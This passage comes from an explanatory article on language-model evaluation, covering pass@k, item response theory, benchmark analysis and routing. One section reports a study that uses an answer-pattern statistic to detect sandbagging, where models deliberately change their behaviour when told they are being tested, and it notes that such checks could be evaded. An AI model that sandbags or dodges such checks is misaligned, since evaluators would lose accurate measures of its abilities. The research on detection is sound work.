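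Even a rise like that doesn't require a new strategy. If training raises a model's success probability on a question from one in 10,000 to one in 200, pass@1024 goes from about 10% to over 99%. Cheng and colleagues prove that shifting weight among existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k at a given *k*. They also report that 12.7% of the trained Qwen model's answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. That is weak evidence that those strategies were new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

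The clearest evidence of new ability comes from an artificial task in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). As the task's problems get harder, their ordinary solutions become less likely to fit into 256 tokens. On the two hardest of five levels, the base model solved none of the problems even with 1,024 attempts at each, while the trained model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

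The length of training may matter too. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that training first concentrates on solutions that already work, which narrows what the model can solve, and later begins to find rare, better ones. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues fits the first stage, but it can't show whether the second stage would have followed.

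### New problems or more reliable answers

A gain at *k* = 1 can also come from finishing on time. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the versions they started from, using eight attempts per problem, and split each gain into three parts. *Finishing* is the gain from answering before the output limit, and *reliability* is the gain from being right more often once finished. *Reach* is the gain on problems that the earlier version finished and got wrong all eight times, minus the loss on problems that the newer version finished and got wrong all eight times. When the output limit was set to each model's training limit, physics scores rose by an average of 1.7 points through finishing, 2.6 through reliability and 0.3 through reach.

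A model that fails eight times could still have a success probability of up to 31%, so Yang's definition of reach is generous to the trained models. Even with this definition, Yang found very little. When Yang resampled or read the solutions to 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up. However, all 20 models had started from versions that already reasoned at length, so they may have had less to gain from training than a raw base model would.

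Agents that use tools might be different. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. They varied the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each. The search limit matters because some questions can't be answered with one search, however often the agent tries. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must first find out who the director is. The table shows how many of 100 questions of each kind the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. It could search up to five times per attempt, except in mathematics, where it had no search tool.

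| Questions | Before training | After training | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the last kind, the trained model scored slightly lower than the base model on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but higher from about *k* = 4. This is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found, and Zhai and colleagues take it as evidence that training let the agent solve questions the base model could not solve with any number of attempts.

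The data don't support a claim that strong. After 64 failures, the base model could still have a success probability of up to 4.6%. If a question has a success probability of 1%, two sets of 64 attempts by the same unchanged model will disagree about half the time on whether it is solvable. The mathematics row, where three questions changed in each direction, shows how easily this happens. A split of five to one has a *p*-value of 0.219, as in the earlier example. Combining the two kinds of search question gives ten to two and a *p*-value of 0.039, which is suggestive. New attempts on those 12 questions would take little compute and would test whether the difference is real. In their own analysis, Zhai and colleagues also attribute the gain to a shift towards strategies that the base model already used.

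The curriculum study by Cai and colleagues found a much larger effect. They used 256 attempts per problem to sort training problems by difficulty. In each of three rounds, they first trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to a few problems at or just beyond the edge of what it could solve. They then applied reinforcement learning to a suitable range of problems. They tested five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Before training, there were 538 cases in which a model failed a problem in all 256 attempts. After training, the model solved the problem at least once in 226 of those cases (42%).

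The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, which means that 38 problems went from solved to unsolved. The 226 that went from unsolved to solved outnumber them by far more than chance would explain. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8.

The teacher's solutions came from outside the model, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model can extend the range of problems a model solves. The result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone would have extended that range.

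Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B passed only 15.2% of MATH-500 on one attempt, yet Wen and colleagues used it to judge mathematical reasoning. If its answers were often cut off or unreadable, it may only have learned to finish or format its answers to some of the "new" problems. Checking why the 538 sets of attempts failed would settle this.

This evidence suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning in mathematics mainly makes models more reliable. The best examples of newly solved problems come from tasks where the base model almost never succeeded, or from training that supplied successful solutions from elsewhere.

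### What large *k* leaves out

No number of failed attempts can prove that a model is unable to solve a question. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that pass@k approaches 1 as *k* grows whenever the success probability is above zero. A model that samples its words gives almost every possible answer some tiny probability, so asking whether it could *ever* be right is not very useful. It is better to state a success rate and the conditions, such as "below 1.2% per attempt with this prompt and output limit".

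A high pass@k also helps users only if they can recognise the correct attempt. A programmer with a good set of tests could use Model B, which is right once in 20 attempts. Someone asking a medical question usually couldn't tell which answer was right, so pass@1 is the relevant number for them. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes pass@1 as what a user gets from a single query, and recommends values of *k* between 2 and 32 for comparing models. Larger values are still useful for studying what training changed, if the answers are hard to guess.

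### Correct answers that don't reach the output

Repeated attempts measure only a model's output. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) tested models on logic problems whose answer is "true", "false" or "unknown", taking the label with the highest probability as the model's answer. Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" on 999 of 1,000 problems with unfamiliar vocabulary and scored 33.3%, no better than chance. A probe using the model's internal numbers from just before the answer got 83.0% of the same problems right.

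A probe's success can be misleading, because researchers train it on problems with known answers and it may learn to work out something the model never uses. Yan and colleagues therefore tried a much simpler correction. They added one number to the model's score for "true" and another to its score for "false", with the same two numbers for every problem. They chose these numbers using separate problems, without looking at the answers, so that each label came up about as often as expected.

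In one problem whose answer was "true", the original scores were −5.89 for "true", −6.18 for "false" and −3.49 for "unknown". Adding 3.25 to the score for "true" and 1.55 to the score for "false" made "true" the highest, at −2.64. Over the 1,000 problems, the correction made 371 wrong answers right and 102 right answers wrong, which raised accuracy to 60.2%. Twenty-five unlabelled examples were enough to set the two numbers.

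Two fixed numbers can't encode the solutions to 1,000 different problems, so the model's scores must already have contained more information about the individual answers than its 33.3% result showed. Repeated attempts would have been a poor way to discover this. If the model had picked among the three labels according to the scores in the example, it would have said "true" about 8% of the time and almost certainly at least once in 50 attempts. But a model guessing among the three labels would also almost certainly have said "true" at least once.

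Yan and colleagues conclude that many apparent reasoning failures are only failures of expression. Their results support this for tasks with fixed labels scored by this method, but open-ended problems have no short list of answers to rebalance. The probes also have limits. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, probe accuracy fell from 91.8% on familiar kinds of problem to 58.3% on a set that varied the depth of the deductions.

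The response still scores 0 in the response table despite internal evidence like this, because the user receives a wrong answer. But the evidence gives the tester a reason to try another answer format before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

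## Estimating ability and question difficulty from the pass/fail table

Repeated attempts measure how often one model solves one question. Item response theory (IRT) combines the results of many models on many questions to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. These estimates have standard errors and allow comparisons between models that answered different questions. But IRT is weakest on rarely solved questions, because their columns in the table contain few correct answers.

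### From one parameter to four

The simplest version of IRT is the one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model. It gives a language model with ability θ this chance of solving a question with difficulty *b*:

*P* = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

A language model has an 88% chance of success on a question if its ability is two units above the question's difficulty, and a 12% chance if its ability is two units below. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7.

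CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used this version in its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. CAISI reports ability in points, and each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a question that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, but the margins of error (46 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro) are too wide to tell which is better.

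If every model answers the same questions, the one-parameter version uses only the totals. A model's estimated ability depends on how many questions it solved, and a question's estimated difficulty depends on how many models solved it. In the invented table at the start, B and C would get the same estimated ability, and Q7 and Q8 the same estimated difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) recommends IRT over a simple failure rate because difficulty should also reflect how capable the failing models are. The one-parameter version takes this into account only when models have attempted different questions.

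The two-parameter version adds the question's discrimination, *a*:

*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Once the question properties are fixed, the best-fitting ability is the value of θ at which

Σ *a x* = Σ *a P*

where *x* is 1 for each question the model solved and 0 for each one it failed. The model's answers therefore affect its estimate only through the total discrimination of the questions it solved. As *Position* (2025) points out, two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates. A less obvious consequence is that hard questions earn no extra credit. If all models answered the same questions, a lone success on a very hard question raises a model's estimated ability exactly as much as a success on an easy question with the same discrimination.

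The four-parameter version is the curve that Land and Bikel used to look for wrong answer keys. It adds a floor *c* for guessing and a ceiling *d* for questions that even the best models sometimes fail:

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

On a four-option question, the floor *c* should be near 0.25. The three-parameter version includes *c* but fixes the ceiling *d* at 1. With a floor or a ceiling, *b* is the ability at which the chance of success is halfway between *c* and *d*.

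Extra parameters don't always help. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted all four versions to eight safety benchmarks, using results from up to 192 models. It compared the versions with AIC, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Letting discrimination vary improved AIC on all eight benchmarks. Adding a floor improved it further on only one, and adding a ceiling on none. The one-parameter version had the best BIC, which penalises parameters more heavily here, on seven of the eight. The models wrote free-form responses, so these results don't show that a multiple-choice test can do without a floor.

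### How much information a question provides

An answer helps to estimate a model's ability if a slightly different ability would have made that answer noticeably more or less likely. In the two-parameter version, a small increase in θ changes the logarithm of the probability of a pass at the rate *a*(1 − *P*), and that of a failure at the rate −*aP*. Statisticians define the information from a question as the average of the squared rate. A pass happens with probability *P* and a failure with probability 1 − *P*, so

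*I* = *P* × *a*²(1 − *P*)² + (1 − *P*) × *a*²*P*² = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

A question provides the most information, *a*²/4, when the model has an even chance of success. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information from all questions. Summing the information assumes that answers to different questions are independent once ability is taken into account. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* warns that this assumption can be a problem for some AI benchmarks.

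Suppose a question has difficulty 3 and a model has ability 1. If the question's discrimination is 1, the model's chance of success is σ(−2), or 0.119, and the information is 0.119 × 0.881 = 0.105. If the discrimination is 2, the chance of success is σ(−4), or 0.018, and the information is 4 × 0.018 × 0.982 = 0.071. The next table adds a model with ability 3 and a four-option version of the same questions, with a floor of 0.25.

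| Question with difficulty 3 | Information at ability 1 | Information at ability 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination 1, no guessing | 0.105 | 0.25 |
| Discrimination 2, no guessing | 0.071 | 1.00 |
| Discrimination 1, floor of 0.25 | 0.028 | 0.15 |
| Discrimination 2, floor of 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.60 |

For a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty, the question with discrimination 2 is four times as informative as the other. For a model two units below that difficulty, it is less informative than the other because its curve is almost flat there. If guessing is ruled out, the order reverses about 1.7 units from the difficulty.

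Guessing makes hard questions much less useful for measuring weaker models. If the questions have discrimination 2 and can't be guessed, a tester needs 25 of them to bring the standard error down to 0.2 for the model with ability 3, and about 350 for the model with ability 1. With four-option questions, the tester needs about 6,900 for the weaker model. If that model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, only about 7% of its passes on such a question come from knowledge.

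### Questions that every model or no model solves

A question that every model in the pool fails, or that every model solves, can't help rank them. It adds the same amount to every model's total, and the order of the ability estimates stays the same whatever difficulty the tester assigns to it.

When every model fails a question, its estimated difficulty rises without limit, because a higher difficulty always fits the results slightly better. As the estimate rises, the information from the question falls to zero. The question could still become useful if a stronger model later solves it.

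The same problem affects a model that passes or fails every question. To address it, analysts add a prior, a starting assumption about which values are plausible. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to keep ability estimates finite in a medical test. When results are this extreme, the prior strongly influences the estimate.

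A question with only one solver causes a related problem. In the invented table, only A, the strongest model, solves Q7. The steeper the curve between A's ability and the next model's, the better it fits, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Only E, the weakest model, solves Q8. If the program allows only positive discriminations, the estimate for Q8 will move towards zero, which makes the difficulty estimate unstable as well. Two questions with the same number of solvers can therefore get discrimination estimates at opposite extremes, each based on a single correct answer.

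### A statistical analysis of Humanity's Last Exam

In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) applied the two-parameter version to part of Humanity's Last Exam. They gave 37 models the 513 multiple-choice questions that don't need an image, about a fifth of the exam, and kept the 29 models that gave readable answers to at least 95% of them. All 29 failed the same 85 questions, an all-fail rate of 16.6%, which left 428 questions for the analysis. On average, 17% of the models solved each remaining question.

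Bad luck can't explain all 85 of those questions. If 29 models guessed blindly among six options, at least one would get a given question right 99.5% of the time. On many of these questions, the models must have tended to pick the same wrong options, or the answer key was wrong.

The exam sorts its questions into eight subjects, and readers often treat the subject scores as measures of separate skills. Sharma and colleagues tested this by simulating tables of the same size in which each model had only one ability, and comparing four statistics with the real data:

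- Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of which models solved which questions. In the simulations they explained 3.1% by chance alone, and a significant result would have needed 4.2%.
- With the effect of general ability removed, questions from the same subject were no more closely related than questions from different subjects.
- In the four subjects with at least 50 questions, abilities estimated from one subject had correlations of 0.81 to 0.87 with overall ability. In the simulations, the lowest of the four averaged 0.82.
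- The typical rank correlation between models' scores in two subjects was 0.43, compared with 0.68 in the simulations. Only 0.6% of the simulations gave a lower value.

The first three results fit a single dominant ability, while the last suggests that the ranking of models changes somewhat from subject to subject. The test based on subject labels is the most sensitive of the four. If subject abilities had a correlation of 0.8, it would have detected them at least 79% of the time, but at 0.9 it would have done so only about a third of the time. Clearly separate subject abilities are therefore unlikely, although small differences could remain. The tests also can't rule out abilities that cut across the subject labels. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, for example, extends IRT to look for such patterns without using labels.

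Sharma and colleagues then added up the information from all 428 questions at each level of ability. The total was highest at an ability of −0.35, and the middle 80% of the models were between −1.14 and −0.26. The total fell sharply above 0, where only the two or three strongest models were. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest estimated ability, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. The questions therefore separate average models better than they rank the leaders, even though their designers meant them to be hard for the leaders.

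The exact location of the peak is unreliable. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so the total is dominated by the questions with the highest discrimination, whose estimates are the least trustworthy. Before Sharma and colleagues capped discrimination at 5, between 14% and 26% of the questions exceeded that value, depending on the random starting point of the calculation. The peak also moved between runs, but the top models and the main differences between subjects stayed the same.

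Engineering was the hardest subject, with a median difficulty of 1.65, but it also had the lowest median discrimination, at 0.77. Computer science and AI had a median difficulty of only 0.10 and the highest median discrimination, at 2.63. Sharma and colleagues point out that 69.1% of the information from engineering questions lies above an ability of 0, a larger share than in any other subject, but the total is small and comes from only 18 questions. At an ability of 1, a question with the median values for engineering provides 0.14 units of information, while a much easier question with the median values for computer science and AI provides 0.54. Adding more engineering questions like these would be an inefficient way to separate the strongest models.

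Guessing may account for some of engineering's low discrimination. If many of the correct answers to a question are guesses, weak models will get it right nearly as often as strong ones. Every question was multiple-choice, with 2 to 21 options, but the analysis has no floor parameter to allow for guessing. The average success rate was 17%, which is what blind guessing would produce with six options, and engineering's was only 13%. Wrong answer keys would also lower discrimination.

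### Why a small pool gives unstable estimates

School tests often have thousands of test-takers and perhaps a hundred questions, but a typical response table for language models has far more questions than models. The study of Humanity's Last Exam estimates the two parameters for each question from 29 answers. For a rarely solved question, 27 or 28 of those answers are wrong.

When few models solve a question, its pass/fail results give only an imprecise estimate of its difficulty. By a rough calculation, if one of 29 models of similar ability solves it, the standard error of its difficulty is about 1 even in the one-parameter version, so a 95% interval covers about four units. With 1,000 such models and the same share of solvers, the standard error would be about 0.17. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) split 1,000 models into random halves and estimated question difficulty separately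 from each half. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.992.

Running the same few models more often gives better estimates of each model's success probability, but it doesn't solve this problem because it doesn't show how models at other ability levels would do. Adding close relatives of a model already in the pool helps little for the same reason. Another option, used in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, is to use the probability that each model assigned to the correct answer as well as its passes and failures.

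Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty, and it may be a less stable property of a question. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted IRT to 250 mathematics problems in each of 11 languages, using 102 models. The average rank correlation between two languages was about 0.5 for difficulty but only about 0.1 for discrimination. Within a single language, separate halves of the model pool gave similar estimates, so Dhar and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to translation. A question that separates models well in English may therefore not separate them well in Swahili.

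The estimates also depend on the program used to compute them. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated response tables under 18,000 conditions, based on six real benchmarks, and tested three versions of IRT and four estimation methods, including a neural network. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle them, but could give unreliable rankings and question estimates when the pool of models was small or its abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Both conditions are common in comparisons of leading models, where a tester may have a dozen models whose abilities fall into two or three clusters.

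Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this instability by randomly splitting their models into two halves and fitting the two-parameter version to each. They picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked the same questions in the second. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that models should refuse, these questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. On HarmBench, a similar test, they kept 38%. This is the winner's curse again, because the highest estimates are partly the result of chance errors that pushed them up.

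Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then used regularisation, which adds priors that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values. The share kept rose to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. Part of this improvement is automatic, because lowering the highest estimates in the first half leaves less room for them to drop in the second. The improvement shows that the estimates are less exaggerated, but not necessarily that the method picks better questions. Regularisation is still worth using, especially because many comparisons have far fewer models than the halves of up to 96 used here.

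### Improbable patterns of answers

IRT can also flag a model whose combination of passes and failures is unlikely for its ability. Suppose a model with ability 0 attempts two easy questions with difficulty −2 and two hard ones with difficulty 2, all with discrimination 1. It has a 0.60 chance of passing both easy questions and failing both hard ones, and a 0.0002 chance of doing the reverse. Both patterns give a score of two out of four and the same estimated ability.

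A statistic called *l*_z measures how unusual a pattern is:

*l*_z = (*L* − *M*) / *S*

*L* is the logarithm of the probability of the observed answers. *M* and *S* are the mean and standard deviation of *L* for a model of that ability. In the example, the likely pattern gets +0.7 and the reverse gets −5.4. A real test needs many more than four questions.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this as a test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately behaves differently in a test to hide its normal behavior. They used 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, counting a refusal as a pass. They told the models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on all requests or only on some. They set the cut-off for *l*_z to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

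| Where the model became more cautious | Runs flagged by *l*_z |
|---|---|
| The category of requests where it was weakest | 90% |
| Requests containing a trigger phrase | 97% |
| All requests | 35% |

A model that changes its behaviour everywhere mostly looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. To detect such changes, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the model's ability on a 40-question test with an earlier estimate of its ability. This comparison flagged 84% of such runs, and using both checks together flagged 94% to 97% of the runs in each of the three groups.

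In this experiment, the models were hiding unsafe behaviour, and their scores went up. A model that hides an ability by deliberately failing some easy questions while passing harder ones should produce the same kind of improbable pattern, but the experiment didn't test that. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that their models followed simple instructions, and that a model trained to avoid detection could be harder to catch.

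Most flags will be false alarms if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 models are sandbagging, and the check catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the other models. It will then flag four or five sandbagging models and nine or ten that are not. A model can also fail easy questions and pass hard ones because it memorised some answers, has a particular strength, or lost points on easy questions through a formatting fault. The tester should read the unexpected answers before drawing a conclusion.

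### Choosing questions with IRT

Testers often use IRT to make benchmarks shorter. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) developed Fluid Benchmarking, a test that adapts its questions to each model. They first estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the questions in six benchmarks, using results from 102 models. Every new model starts with the same question. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the remaining question that is most informative at that ability level. The next question is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one.

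Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on versions of six models saved at different stages of training. They ranked these versions on one benchmark and compared the ranks with those on another benchmark meant to test the same skill. The table gives the average difference in rank, so lower is better.

| Questions per benchmark | Random questions, accuracy | Random questions, IRT ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
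|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Most of the gain comes from scoring by IRT ability instead of accuracy. Choosing questions adaptively helps most on very short tests and makes almost no difference to the ranks with 500 questions. Similarly, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that on three of their safety benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen questions predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 questions, random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

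Fluid Benchmarking also avoids most questions with wrong answer keys, because these tend to have low discrimination. Random sets of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for adaptive sets. But a question that only an otherwise weak model solves also gets low discrimination, so the method will tend to skip questions that could reveal an unusual strength.

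The top of the scale is also a problem, because all the questions that none of the 102 models solved get the same maximum difficulty. A new model stronger than all of them will soon reach these questions, and the program can't rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend regularly updating the estimates with results from newer models.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) points out that adaptive tests also make direct comparisons harder, because each model answers different questions. McNemar's test, for example, can use only the questions that both models answered. A fixed set is usually better for comparing a few models on hard questions.

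In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) used IRT to select such a fixed set. They started with 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks and results from 12 models, eight strong and four weak. A neural network estimated each model's ability and all four parameters for each question. They then selected the 1,000 questions with the most information and used Kendall's τ to compare the resulting model ranking with one based on human preferences. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair.

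Among the strong models, τ was 0.905 for the selected questions and 0.238 for all 41,871. These values are consistent with a ranking of seven models, which has 21 pairs, in which case the selected questions agreed with human preferences on 20 pairs and the full set on 13. With weaker models included, selecting questions raised τ only from 0.644 to 0.689, or about one more pair in 45. Zhou and colleagues estimated the question parameters from the same models they ranked. The human preferences came from elsewhere, so the result isn't circular, but a test on new models would be more convincing.

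Questions selected by discrimination alone separated strong models from weak ones but not strong models from each other, because the strong models all got the same score. The information formula predicts this when the models' ability is far above the questions' difficulty, even if the questions have very high discrimination.

The ceiling parameter can be misleading for rarely solved questions. Zhou and colleagues found an average ceiling of 0.64 for GPQA Diamond, which would mean even an extremely able model fails about a third of the questions. They attribute low ceilings mainly to poorly written questions. But in its 2026 evaluation, CAISI measured GPT-5.5 at 96% on the same benchmark. With only eight strong models, the program couldn't distinguish flawed questions from ones that were still too hard. The same confusion may explain why Zhou and colleagues rated even the hardest questions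 far below the ability of the best models, even though those models still failed many of them.

The best way to select questions also depends on what the shorter test is for. Dhar and colleagues kept the most informative half of the questions in a multilingual version of MMLU and checked how well it reproduced the full set's ranking of models they had left out of the fitting. With the two-parameter version, the rank correlation was 0.93 when they selected by difficulty alone and 0.83 when they also used discrimination. With all three parameters of the three-parameter version, it was 0.69. Zhou and colleagues wanted to match human preferences instead, so for them a set that changes the ranking can be an improvement.

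None of these methods can rate a question that no model has attempted. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) stresses that IRT can't predict results on questions left out of the fitting. A tester who writes new hard questions to check a lone success therefore has to run several models on them before IRT can estimate their difficulty.

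## Separating general ability from particular strengths

Standard IRT gives each model a single ability score. That works well if a stronger model solves everything a weaker one solves and more, but it misses particular strengths if models of similar overall ability solve different questions. Solving a question that few models solve suggests high general ability in the first case, but may reflect a particular strength in the second.

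### Nested and crossed results

In the invented table at the start, A solves every question that B, C and D solve, plus Q7, so their results are nested within A's. B and C each solve two questions that the other fails, so their results cross.

In a perfectly nested pool, only the strongest model can be a lone solver. Its lone successes confirm that it is the strongest, but they aren't evidence that it is especially good at one kind of question. A lone success by a weak model, like E's on Q8, would never occur, so a tester who saw one should suspect luck, a wrong answer key or a fault in the run. Where results cross, a lone success by an average model may come from a particular strength.

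A tester can see which case is closer by counting the questions that only the weaker of two models solves. With perfect nesting, there are none. If the two models' successes were unrelated, the share of such questions would be the weaker model's success rate times the stronger model's failure rate, or 12% for models that score 60% and 80%. Luck also produces such questions, so it helps to know how many results change between two runs of the same model.

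Results from real pools of models are far from nested. In their study of routers, Lu and colleagues took every pair of models in which one answered a question correctly and the other didn't, and checked how often a router had ranked the successful model higher. If results were nested, a router could get every pair right by ranking the models by overall accuracy, which is easy to learn. The 12 routers in this check got 64% to 69% of the pairs right on two benchmarks and 76% to 89% on the other three, compared with 50% for guessing. General ability therefore explains a good deal, as it did in the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, where most of the evidence fitted one dominant ability, but ranking models by it alone puts many pairs in the wrong order.

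### Strengths that follow the form of the answer

Crossed results don't always come from different skills. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues analysed the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their method, LSIRM, adds a map to the one-parameter version of IRT. Every model and every question gets a position on the map, and the logarithm of a model's odds of success is

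θ − *b* − *D*

where θ and *b* are ability and difficulty as before, and *D* is the distance between the model and the question on the map. Of two equally difficult questions, a model has the better chance on the one that lies closer to it. The program chooses the positions that best fit the response table, without seeing the questions or their answers.

Luo and colleagues then found that neighbouring questions often had the same correct answer. In a task called Navigation, the 145 questions whose answer is "No" formed one cluster and the 105 whose answer is "Yes" formed another. To measure this, they checked whether each question's ten nearest neighbours from the same task shared its correct answer. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means that all ten always match, yes-or-no questions scored 0.96, true-or-false questions 0.89 and questions with lettered options 0.37.

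Three models show the effect on Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth.

| Model | Solved when the answer is "Yes" (122 questions) | Solved when the answer is "No" (128 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 | 0 |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 | 128 |
| calme | 111 | 118 |

In a response table, BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma would look like perfect specialists, because each solves every question that the other fails. But a program that always answered "Yes" and another that always answered "No" would get the same scores. A rare success on a yes-or-no question is therefore weak evidence of a particular strength until the tester has checked how the model does when the other answer is correct.

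Part of the clustering comes from the scoring method. In a separate test of 17 models on four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues kept the prompt the same but compared the probabilities of the option letters instead of the full option texts. This raised the clustering score by 0.063 (95% interval 0.037 to 0.095). In a related check that moved the letters to different options, 18 models kept the same option 57% of the time and the same letter only 19% of the time, so they weren't simply favoring particular letters.

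To find out how much the form of the answer affects rankings, Luo and colleagues estimated how much better or worse each model does on questions with each of 41 correct answers, such as "Yes" or "A". They then ranked the models with and without these effects. The totals for two of the models, a tuned version of the small Phi-3-mini and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, differ by only 14 questions.

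| | Phi | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Questions solved | 3,253 | 3,239 |
| Questions solved by this model but not the other | 1,086 | 1,072 |
| Rank with the answer contribution | 396 | 344 |
| Rank without it | 814 | 97 |

On 2,158 of the questions, exactly one of the two models succeeded. The expected number would be about 2,830 if their successes were unrelated, and 14 if they were nested, meaning that one model solved every question the other did. Their results are therefore much closer to unrelated than to nested.

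The ranks without the answer contribution aren't necessarily closer to the truth. When Luo and colleagues let the effect of each answer differ from task to task, the two models ranked 615 and 229 without the answer contribution. Removing the contribution moved the typical model 22 places, down from 61 before. In the test with 17 models, a similar adjustment for option letters made the ranking agree less with the one based on full option texts (the rank correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.88). The near-tie looks odd for models of such different sizes, and DeepSeek's estimated penalty was especially large on yes-or-no questions, so its answer format is worth checking. But the main lesson is that a ranking can depend heavily on how the analyst treats the form of the answer.

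Some differences remain after this adjustment. In a separate analysis of 100 models, Luo and colleagues hid some of the results and predicted them, first from ability, difficulty, task and correct answer, and then with the map added. The map raised the typical probability assigned to the actual result from about 70% to 72%, and it improved the predictions in all ten repetitions. So there are consistent patterns that task and answer don't capture, but they are small on average. The program had already used other results from the same models and questions, so this doesn't show that the map could predict success on new questions.

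### How much the type of task explains

A strength tied to a type of task is more useful, because a user can recognise the type in advance. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 14 models the same 98 questions in Korean, English and Hindi, 294 in total. The questions covered seven types of task: knowledge, school mathematics, following instructions, extracting data, calling software tools, recognising when no tool is suitable, and programming.

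Lee ran the whole test twice with identical settings and the models' randomness set to zero, but 221 of the 4,116 scores (5.37%) changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changes and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32. Programming accounted for 73 of the changes and mathematics for one, so testers should measure the effect of reruns on the kind of question in dispute.

To limit the effect of this variation, Lee counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right in both runs. By this measure, Claude Opus 5 was the best single model, and at least one other model solved 29 of the questions it missed. Lee then tried simple rules for choosing a model.

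| Choice of model | Questions solved | Gain over Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 for everything | 245 | – |
| Best model for each language | 248 | 3 |
| Best model for each task type | 266 | 21 |
| Best model for each task type and language | 268 | 23 |
| Any model that solved the question (oracle) | 274 | 29 |

Task type seems to explain most of the gap. Only six of the 29 questions need a more specific explanation, and five of those are programming problems. This pattern isn't visible in the models' overall scores. The top seven of the 14 models scored within nine questions of each other, and five different models came first across ten reasonable scoring rules.

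But Lee used the same questions to choose the best model for each task type and to score that choice, as the paper acknowledges, so selection bias inflates the gain. If 14 equally good models each solved a random 83% of the 294 questions, choosing the best model for each of the seven types afterwards would appear to solve about 16 more questions than the best single model. Real models fail many of the same questions, so the false gain here should be smaller, but it probably accounts for some of the 21-question gain.

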